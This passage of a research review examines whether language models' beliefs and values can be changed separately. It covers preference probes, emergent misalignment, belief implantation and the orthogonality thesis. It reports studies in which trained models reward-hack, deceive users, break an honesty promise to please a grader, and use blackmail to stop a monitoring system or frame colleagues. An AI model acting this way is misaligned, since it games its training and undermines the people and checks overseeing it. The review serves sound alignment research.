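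However, the sign changed only for Gemma, and only when the researchers read the score at the end of a response. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed but didn't reverse when they read Gemma's score at the end of the user's request, or Qwen's score at either position.

The steering results are stronger evidence that the vector isn't a description of the task, and they suggest it means something closer to "do this one" than to "this one is harmless". Kross usually chose whichever task the researchers had added the vector to, including harmless tasks that his prompt told him to despise. If the vector represented harmlessness, adding it to a harmless task should have made him less likely to choose that task. Five other characters, including a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist and a slacker who hates effort, could be steered in the same way. Across all six characters, the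 average probability of choosing a task went from 0.05 to 0.95.

Gilg and colleagues also considered whether the vector might represent obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, adding it to a harmless task should have pushed Kross towards the harmful one, because his prompt told him to cause harm. They also trained the probe on the Assistant, which had no persona prompt to obey. In another test, they told the model, for example, that it loved cheese and found mathematics tedious, then offered it tasks that combined the two. The prompt didn't specify how appealing a mathematics problem about cheese should be, but changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

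They accept that this evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is in the model's context. Adding the vector to a task's words might just make the task stand out. But prominence doesn't easily explain another result. They gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. Both versions make the talks prominent. In 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, the change raised the probe's score for the relevant task more than for any of the other 49 tasks.

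The preference vector is therefore a good candidate for an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the system rather than what it is like. Researchers can also use the vector to change what Gemma chooses, which is evidence for separability under intervention. This evidence is incomplete because the test also requires the model's beliefs to stay the same, and nobody has shown that a steered Gemma would describe the tasks as accurately as before.

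### How much do the characters share?

Gilg and colleagues tested how much of the preference vector the characters share by applying the Assistant's probe to the other six. They compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed each character had the Assistant's preferences.

The Assistant's probe predicted every character's preferences better than the Assistant's utilities did. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so assuming that he shared the Assistant's tastes would give predictions slightly worse than chance. But the probe's predictions from the activations that Gemma produced as Kross correlated at 0.24 with his preferences. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity of the two characters' utilities would predict.

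The sharing is only partial, however. When the researchers trained a probe on one character and used it on another, its predictions correlated on average 0.43 with the second character's utilities and 0.67 with the first's (excluding the Assistant), so the probe still mostly reflected the character it was trained on. Probes trained on four characters did much better on new ones than probes trained on one, even with the same number of tasks. This suggests that the characters have something in common that a probe trained on only one can't isolate well.

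The characters may share less when training, rather than a prompt, creates them. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist. The original Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of only 0.05 with the Assistant's. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the Assistant's probe did transfer to characters created by training. Still, someone who relied on an old probe to watch for dangerous preferences could miss those that further training had added.

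### Why do true statements score higher?

The preference vector also responds to truth. Gilg and colleagues gave the models 500 true and 500 false statements of common knowledge, all of which both models had judged correctly in all three tries. Each statement appeared either in a user's request that the model say it or as the model's answer to a question. True statements scored higher on average in both models, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen true statement would score higher than a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

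The probe therefore fails the read-out test as a measure of preference, because a high score could mean either that the model favours a sentence or that it takes the sentence to be true. Whether this shows a deeper entanglement of preference and belief depends on why true statements score higher.

A language model might represent truth and preference partly with the same activations, along a shared axis. According to Gilg and colleagues, Yi-Long Lu and colleagues (2025) found such an axis in an earlier model, Qwen2.5-14B. They extracted it from the model's value judgments, and it also controlled the model's answers about sentiment and whether statements were true. If a model believed and approved with the same state, that state would be something like a besire.

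Another possibility is that the Assistant prefers to say true things. Developers train assistants to be honest, and both versions of the test present the statement as something the model says. An honest person who had to choose a sentence to say would also choose a true one. She would need both a belief about which sentence is true and a desire to tell the truth, which is consistent with the Humean view.

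The results for dishonest characters seem to support this second explanation. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, the gap between true and false statements went from 1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher. Gemma presumably still represented which statements were true, since a liar has to know the truth to avoid it. If the vector measured what Gemma took to be true, the scores should have stayed roughly the same. The lying prompts had smaller effects in Qwen.

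But these results are less decisive than they look. An instruction to lie also reversed the probe's scores on the separate text-encoding network, which wasn't playing a character, so the words of the prompt may explain part of the reversal. Gilg and colleagues also cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that representations that seem to encode whether something is factual can change over a conversation to suit the model's role. When Gemma plays a liar, its representation of truth might reverse along with its preferences, so truth and preference could share an axis throughout.

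A more mundane explanation is that the probe learned to use truth because of the tasks in its training data. The Assistant's least favourite tasks included making fake videos of satisfied customers and finding supplements that someone could falsely claim reverse ageing. Suppose one activation represents whether a text is honest and another represents how much the model favours a task. If the model usually disfavours dishonest tasks, both activations help predict utilities, so a probe may give weight to both. It would then give true statements higher scores even though the model represents truth and preference separately. A probe trained on tasks that were equally honest might not have this problem.

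Researchers could help decide between these explanations by giving Gemma a false statement, such as that spiders have six legs, adding the preference vector to the statement's words, and then asking how many legs spiders have. If Gemma answered "six", the vector would be changing what Gemma takes to be true. If Gemma became more willing to repeat the statement in a story but still answered "eight", the vector would be changing only what Gemma prefers to say. Until someone tries this, the honest Assistant seems the better explanation, mainly because the test questions were about things the model would say.

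### A good deed and an expensive watch

The evidence is clearer that one kind of evaluation can interfere with other judgments. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and with high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each sentence with different numbers of grammatical errors, 68 in total. They made another 68 by adding a background object at four price levels. In one version, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio watch on the nurse's wrist, and in another, a $7,500 Omega.

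People distinguished morality from grammar. On average, 41 people rated each sentence, and the correlation between their moral ratings and other people's ratings of its grammar was only 0.05. In the test set, the correlation between people's moral ratings of the actions and the real prices of the objects was also 0.05. The researchers didn't ask people to estimate the prices.

Economic value ratings from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had a correlation of 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with the real price. Most other models did better, but many also gave higher economic ratings to sentences about good deeds.

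| Model | Correlation of economic ratings with morality | Correlation with real price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Some models may not have understood that the question was about the watch. Cho and colleagues asked them to rate the economic value of each sentence on a scale from nearly nothing to over a million dollars. A sentence about saving a life could reasonably get a high rating because a life is worth a lot. Since no people answered the same question, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from this ambiguity.

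The grammar results don't have this problem. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of grammar and morality had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children. A sentence about spending one's retirement money on clean water for villages got 9.29, even though it contained an error. Morality affected the model's grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected its moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Larger commercial models and Qwen3-32B didn't show the effect. The number of weights in a model was almost unrelated to how much it confused the two kinds of value, but models from the same family tended to be similar.

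Models might give crimes and grammatical errors low ratings simply because both are rare in ordinary text. Cho and colleagues tested this using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, sentences with higher perplexity did get lower grammar ratings, but perplexity was not significantly related to the moral ratings. When sentences with different numbers of errors were matched for perplexity, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

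To find the source of the effect in the activations, the researchers then subtracted the average activations for 48 descriptions of bad actions from the average for 48 descriptions of good ones to get a morality vector. When they reversed the part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations that lay along this vector, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Its moral ratings got worse, as expected, but the change had no consistent effect on unrelated ratings, such as those of animals' sizes. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the model's economic and grammatical judgments. However, merely removing the part along the vector, instead of reversing it, didn't reliably disrupt even the moral ratings.

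Post-training probably didn't originally cause the overlap, because the same kinds of value also overlapped in the activations of models that had only been pretrained. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of the word "good" are partly responsible. People write about good deeds, good sentences and good watches, and a model that learns to predict the word may represent these kinds of goodness similarly.

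Cho and colleagues' experiment concerns how evaluation affects factual judgment, not desire, because the models never chose or pursued anything. A moral rating may only be a belief about what is right, and someone can believe that donating a kidney is admirable without wanting to do it. So the experiment doesn't show that wanting something makes a model believe it. But it does make a shared axis for truth and preference more plausible, since in some models a representation of one kind of goodness already affects judgments that should have nothing to do with it. Read-outs from such models also call for caution, because a researcher who asked for a price could get a partly moral answer.

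### A map, a plan and a useless key

Models keep facts apart from goals better when the facts are about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid of up to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and told the model to reach the goal square. The model could reason in writing before each move.

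A small neural network, used as a probe on activations recorded before this reasoning, correctly identified about 70–75% of the squares as open, wall, agent or goal. A linear probe identified only 39% on grids where the neural network did best, so the map isn't stored in as simple a form as the preference vector. The map was also blurred. The neural network often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average within two squares of the right place.

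The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves in this decoded map to test whether its mistakes were reasonable given what it believed. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct in the decoded one. But a wrong map will sometimes fit a wrong move by luck, and overall the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% compared with 82.5%). The decoded map is probably a rough copy of what the agent uses.

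They also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten moves. Before the model reasoned, the best probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%, but the probe was worse at predicting sequences of five or more moves. Gemma shows a similar progression when it chooses between tasks. The preference vector has its main effect on the words of the tasks, in the middle layers. A few layers later, Gilg and colleagues could reverse more than half of Gemma's choices by replacing the activations at the end of the user's message with those from a prompt that listed the tasks in the opposite order. As in the Sokoban network, information about the options seems to give way to a choice as the model gets closer to acting.

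Editing the grid agent's activations mostly failed to change its behaviour. The researchers copied in activations from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place, but this affected its moves only when done in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

Some of the agent's behaviour suggests that the prompt isn't the only source of its goals. In grids with a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In other grids, where two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

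A Humean could explain the detours by either a false belief that the key would help or a trained desire for keys. To find out which, researchers could tell the agent that the key opens nothing and see whether it still makes the detours. If it stops, it probably had the false belief. If it keeps collecting keys while correctly reporting that they are useless, it would be more natural to say that it wants them.

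## Does retraining a model's beliefs change its values, and the reverse?

A developer can't tell from the overlap between truth and preference in a model's activations whether she can change the model's beliefs without changing its values, or the reverse. To find out, she has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on far less text than pretraining uses, and see what else changes. She might teach it false facts and then test its values, or teach it bad behaviour and then test its knowledge.

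Some side effects would not be signs of entanglement, as Hume's fruit example shows. A model that comes to believe that cakes bake best at 450°F should set ovens hotter. It would be more surprising if this false belief also led the model to approve of blackmail, because the two are unrelated.

### False answers and bad character

Training a model on plain facts can change its behavior as well as its knowledge. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on biographical facts, each harmless by itself, could shift a model's whole character, and that training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

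In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless but false answers could also make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, they made five sets of wrong answers, ranging from nearly right to absurd. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, a mild answer put it in Madrid and an absurd one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained control models on correct answers.

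The models then answered open-ended questions on other subjects. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of their answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became after learning to give them. The models mostly kept their general knowledge. Their scores on MMLU, a standard exam covering many subjects, fell a little after some of the trivia training, but they didn't fall further when the answers were more wrong.

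It is doubtful that the model acquired the new beliefs that seem to have changed its values. It wrote wrong answers when it answered freely, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answers a higher probability. A person who did this would be lying or joking. The training may have taught the model a kind of dishonesty, and other bad behaviour may have come with it.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events whose real outcomes the model knew, and prepared two sets of training data that gave the same false outcome for each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model saw only questions and answers.

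Both sets taught the model to state the false outcome, but the coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The researchers also used a probe to measure how much more strongly each fine-tuned model represented the true outcome than the false one. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that favored the true outcome more strongly on this measure tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

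If beliefs and values were entangled, we would expect the reverse. The results make more sense if the training damaged the model's values by making it say things it didn't believe. However, there were only 12 events, and the two sets of answers also differed in wording. The probe is also hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe distinguished them from true ones, even though the model became more misaligned. The probe and the multiple-choice questions can't both be reliable measures of what these models believe.

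### What the same act can teach

*Knowingly Wrong* builds on a 2025 discovery that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026.

In a control, the user asked for the same insecure code to teach a class, and the misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The models learned something different from giving a teacher an example of a flaw, which is helpful, than from slipping a flaw into somebody's program, which is a betrayal.

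An example of insecure code, like the choices that Ann and Ben shared, doesn't by itself show what its author wants. A wish to help explains the code well if the user asked for a flawed example, but malice or carelessness explains it better if she didn't. Training on many such examples could strengthen the tendency that best explains them.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same dependence on framing when they studied reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score without doing what the developers intended. Models that learned to do this also cooperated with malicious people and undermined oversight. When the researchers told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned.

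Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct programs would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the program. By the end of training, it cheated nearly every time. They then measured misalignment with several tests, such as whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Satvik Golechha and colleagues also repeated the experiment but found no measurable benefit from the prompt, so the result may depend on the model or the set-up.

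### A belief that didn't help

If a prompt can prevent misalignment by saying that cheating is acceptable, a lasting belief that it is might work too. Jose and Stastny tried to give their model that belief before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved more of its own cheating.

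It still became misaligned when it learned to cheat, and more so than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Some of the misalignment came from the documents alone, which made it do worse on the blackmail test before it had cheated.

A different set of documents had the intended effect. Jose and Stastny trained the original model on about 19,000 documents that said reward hackers tend to judge actions by their results. When this model later learned to cheat, it answered many more ethical questions that way. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The model had apparently learned from the documents what reward hackers are like, and became more like them when it learned to cheat.

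Jose and Stastny conclude that training on their documents can create a new association between traits but does not easily override an old one. Before it was trained on documents praising reward hacking, the model had probably learned from ordinary text that people who cheat are untrustworthy in other ways. A small amount of later training changed what it said about cheating but did not remove that association.

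A Humean can accept that a new belief and a new habit together produced a new value. Hume denied that reasoning alone could produce a desire, but training isn't reasoning, and it could create a desire just as a head injury could remove one. The result still counts against separability in training, because the model's beliefs about a type of agent affected which values it acquired from becoming that type of agent.

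### Can misconduct change beliefs about history?

Most studies of emergent misalignment measure what models say and do. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also used probes to check whether models' representations of truth changed. It compared misaligned models with models playing historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false, for example that a substance called the aether carries light waves.

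The probe's scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model played the character well without coming to represent the character's claims as true. Putting biographical facts in a prompt also made little difference to the scores, even when there were enough facts to make the model play the character.

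Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the same model to give bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Its scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who had committed them, but hardly changed for false statements on neutral subjects.

The researchers also presented each model with a false claim as if the model had made it, then asked whether it was sure. The misaligned model stood by the claim 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the historical characters. On other questions, it reasoned from such claims 82% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the historical characters.

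Bad medical advice contains false statements, so training on it may have changed the model's beliefs directly. But Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model trained on insecure code, which contains no claims about history or medicine. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either, because models given as much training in a character changed less.

A sceptic could say that the probe detects approval as well as truth. The two can be hard to tell apart, as the work on Gemma's preference vector showed, and a statement that endorses a dictator is partly a value judgment. The objection is weaker for a statement that a massacre never happened, because that is a question of fact, and someone could approve of a massacre while knowing that it took place.

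The result is therefore some of the best evidence that values and beliefs are entangled in training. The model learned to mislead people about their health or their software and also came to represent denials of atrocities as closer to the truth. The second change doesn't follow from the first, but people who would do harm of one kind and people who deny atrocities may resemble each other in the text a model learns from, as with the gardeners who distrusted weedkiller and liked hedgehogs.

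A third method of training a character, called open character training, had results between those of the other two. In this method, a model learns from a written description of a character and from its own reflections in that character's voice. The scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.12, and the model defended those beliefs 62% of the time. It also denied modern discoveries much more often than the original model did. This is less surprising, since the training included the character's view of the world.

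*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training, and less so after further training had mostly undone the harmful training. This doesn't show that beliefs and desires are entangled, because a person whose desires change should also change her beliefs about what she wants.

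The training may remove good values more than it adds bad ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a pretrained model, the aligned assistant made from it, and a misaligned version of that assistant. The pretrained and misaligned models gave a harmful answer similarly high probabilities, while the aligned model gave it a much lower probability. But if fine-tuning had simply erased the earlier safety training, the misaligned models should also agree to harmful requests, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that they can still refuse these. Erasure also wouldn't obviously explain why training on the same code does no damage when a teacher asks for it.

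### Implanting a belief

To test whether a model's beliefs can change while its values stay the same, researchers need a way to change its beliefs. The most successful method so far is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Jose and Stastny used. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, have a language model write thousands of articles, textbooks and reports from that world, and train another model on them.

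In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep the resulting beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each claim. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

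A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote oven software and considered it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Except for the more absurd claims, models mostly kept their implanted beliefs when researchers told them that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also kept them through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. A model given a claim only in a prompt often gave it up under such pressure. Editing a model's weights directly, one fact at a time, worked worse than either training or prompting.

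Slocum and colleagues also found that standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all about recent events.

Researchers can implant beliefs that behave in most ways like a model's own, as long as the claims aren't too absurd. But the experiments tested only beliefs. Nobody asked the model with the implanted belief about hot ovens whether it would still tell the truth or which tasks it preferred, and Slocum and colleagues say that implanting beliefs about what is good or right remains to be studied. To show that beliefs and values are separate, we would also need evidence that a model's values stay the same when its beliefs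 change.

### Changing what a model thinks its master wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, come closer to supplying the other half. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to satisfy the grader, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They trained a second copy to satisfy users and a third to satisfy OpenAI's leadership.

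They then used synthetic documents to change each copy's beliefs about what these authorities wanted. In one version, the grader wanted lists built with comprehensions, a compact Python expression, and users wanted ordinary loops. In the other, the grader wanted loops and users wanted comprehensions. The researchers did the same for other pairs of authorities. A copy that kept its aim should switch between comprehensions and loops to suit the authority it had learned to please.

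This is what happened on short programming tasks. Each copy wrote code in whichever style the documents said its own authority preferred. The documents changed what the copies believed about how to please someone, but not whom they tried to please. Given the same documents about graders and users, the copy that wanted to please graders wrote one kind of code, and the copy that wanted to please users wrote the other.

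However, these aims were simple, and the researchers had trained them in deliberately. Changing one belief at a time was also harder than expected. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's wishes. A copy trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. The inference was sensible, but it means researchers can't assume that the belief they implanted is the only one that changed.

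The same study shows that a change of belief can easily look like a change of values. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run without safety training. Each had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

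One explanation for the fall from 87% to 9% is that the late version wanted to please the grader all along and learned how from the documents. This is a better explanation than that it learned to value honesty, although the fall alone could suggest either. If it only wanted to please the grader, its apparent honesty would last only as long as it served that purpose.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discuss an AI's tendency to cheat, without showing any cheating, can raise or lower how often the model cheats. The documents may have changed what the model values or only what it thinks people expect of it. To find out, researchers would have to tell the model that people expect the opposite and see whether its behaviour changes again.

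### A liking for cats, taught with numbers

It is harder to change a model's values without teaching it anything about the world, because nearly any text about what is good also contains information. Subliminal learning, discovered by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers it produced. Although the numbers contained no reference to cats, the second model sometimes developed a preference for cats too. It might name the cat as its favourite animal, or begin an answer with "Purrfect!"

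The numbers contain no information about cats, so the second model can't have reasoned its way to liking cats from anything it learned about them. If its knowledge stayed the same, only its values changed. But training on the numbers somehow changed the weights enough to make the model like cats, and it could have changed some beliefs too, even though the numbers contain no facts.

The effect may also depend on the training method. LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that this method is responsible for the effect. If so, subliminal learning is evidence about how LoRA changes networks, but may be little evidence about how networks in general store preferences.

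### Is there a double dissociation?

Neurologists have long faced a similar problem. If a brain injury affects a patient's speech but not her understanding, the two may depend on different parts of the brain. Or speech may just be more demanding, so that any moderate injury affects it first. The case for different parts is much stronger if another patient speaks fluently but understands little. Such a pair of cases is called a double dissociation.

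To show that a network's beliefs and values are separate, we need evidence that training can change each without the other. Suppose both depend on a single quantity, and that a test of belief detects any change in it above 1, while a test of values detects only changes above 3. Training that changes the quantity by 2 would then seem to change beliefs but not values. No training could seem to change values but not beliefs, because the belief test would detect any change that the values test detects. If researchers found both patterns with the same two tests, they could reject this single-quantity explanation.

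The results so far fill in the possibilities as follows.

| | Effect on beliefs | Effect on values |
|---|---|---|
| Training aimed at beliefs | Slocum and colleagues implanted plausible false claims that the model used and defended | Højmark and colleagues found that models kept their trained aims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found less misalignment when a model came to believe the false claim |
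| Training aimed at conduct or preferences | Sturgeon and colleagues found little change on neutral subjects, but false claims about atrocities came to look truer | Insecure code and reward hacking led to broad misalignment, and numbers passed on a liking for cats |

The results resemble a double dissociation between beliefs and values, though not a clean one. Implanting beliefs about coding style left models' aims intact, and training models in misconduct changed their values without much affecting their beliefs on neutral subjects. But these results come from different models and different measures. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model still served the same authority, while Sturgeon and colleagues counted misaligned answers. Nobody has shown that implanting beliefs about coding style would not increase misaligned answers.

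A clean experiment would start with four copies of one model. Researchers would teach the first copy a set of false facts, give the second new preferences, do both to the third, and train the fourth, as a control, on true facts it already knew. They would then give every copy the same tests of belief and preference. The tests would need to cover beliefs that often accompany the new preferences in human writing, since those seem most likely to change. If each kind of training changed only its target, and the third copy showed the same two changes together, that would be good evidence that training can change those beliefs and preferences separately.

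Even this would not show that the network stores them in different parts, because two quantities can share many weights and still change separately.

### Entangled values or blunt tools?

When training changes something it wasn't meant to change, the method may simply be imprecise, so the side effect alone doesn't show that the target and the thing affected have the same function. In the post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, for example, implanting a false fact in a model with three billion weights also changed its beliefs on unrelated subjects. A model with eight billion weights kept those beliefs more reliably.

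Clumsy training doesn't seem to fully explain emergent misalignment, since we would expect its side effects to be scattered at random and to shrink in larger models. Instead, training on misconduct changed models' beliefs about atrocities much more than their beliefs on neutral subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar pattern after training models on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political opinions changed less on subjects further from the training data, but the training still affected their behavior on a test for gender bias. The self-awareness study also cites earlier work in which larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment.

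The side effects also depend on what the model was like before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before that training partly predicted how it would do on each question. They also tried different training schedules to find a solution that performed the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but didn't find a convincing one.

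*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared many models and training settings and reached a similar conclusion. For any two subjects, the amount of bad behaviour a model learned in one closely predicted the amount that appeared in the other. This relationship was about the same across model families and sizes. Changing the usual training settings, or adding standard penalties for large changes to the model, could reduce how much the bad behaviour spread, but generally only by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour too.

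This is what we would expect if the behaviours were entangled, but it doesn't show that they have to be. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained models with an added penalty on how far their outputs moved from those of the original model, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. They argue that training usually finds the broad solution because it is easier to learn. Training can also find the narrow solution when something, such as this penalty, favours it.

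The examples can also supply such a reason. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), how far a behaviour spreads depends on which persona the training context evokes. If a training prompt already describes the bad trait, the model may show less of it in other contexts. The prompt accounts for the behaviour, so training is less likely to change the model's usual character. The teacher's request for insecure code probably worked in much the same way.

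The side effects of fine-tuning seem to follow associations that the model learned from human writing. Training uses those associations because they are an easy way to fit the examples, so the side effects are not accidents of a crude method, nor do they prove that values and beliefs are inseparable. A developer who wants an unusual combination of beliefs and values has to know which associations to guard against and make it harder for training to rely on them. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the false answers in any of the training sets about recent events, although some of those sets made the model much more misaligned than others.

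## What would entanglement mean for orthogonality and for the claim about arguments?

Suppose beliefs and values are entangled in many trained networks, so that training usually can't change one without changing the other. The implications depend on whether we are asking which minds could exist, how hard it would be to build them, or which ones people are likely to build. Entanglement would not directly imply that the orthogonality thesis is false, or that AI systems will become kinder as they learn more.

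### Weak orthogonality without Hume

Weak orthogonality is only a claim about which agents can exist. A survey of trained networks can't refute it, because those networks are only some of the agents that could exist. An opponent needs an argument that covers every possible design.

Some anti-Humeans might have an argument against the orthogonality thesis. If certain beliefs about right and wrong motivate anyone who holds them, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold them, then all sufficiently intelligent agents would share some motivation. If Hume was right, no belief motivates by itself and this argument fails. But Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and described three ways this could happen.

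Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent could have a desire strong enough to override them. Suppose a machine's belief that cruelty is wrong motivates it to avoid cruelty with a strength of 5, and its desire for paperclips motivates it to make them with a strength of 50. The belief motivates the machine, contrary to Hume, but the machine will still be cruel if that produces enough paperclips. This argument works only if desires can outweigh motivating beliefs. McDowell thought that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, her other motives stop influencing her. But to refute weak orthogonality, an anti-Humean would have to say this about every possible intelligent agent, virtuous or not.

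A highly intelligent system might also lack the motivating beliefs. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, including at getting all his dental appointments scheduled for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if some moral facts move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might be unable to understand them and still be a superb engineer.

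A machine that deals with people only needs to know what they consider wrong and how they will react, and it can learn this without deciding whether they are right. This is a reply to the objection that an agent clever enough to discover new physics could presumably discover ethics too. Yudkowsky adds that defining "intelligent" to exclude a paperclip maximiser makes no practical difference, because a machine that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star is just as powerful whatever we call it.

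Finally, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might have nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. The Q-learner in the corridor is a very simple system with this property, and its algorithm could learn to reach either end. So a design that the Humean picture did not fit at all might still be able to acquire many different goals.

Weak orthogonality is hard to refute because it is such a modest claim. Bostrom points out that it doesn't mean we could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of our choosing in practice. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values, which implies that some goals are likelier than others. A small poll in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that people often interpret the thesis as a stronger claim. Asked what it implies, 14 of 16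 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, though some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other.

### Do values change as agents get smarter?

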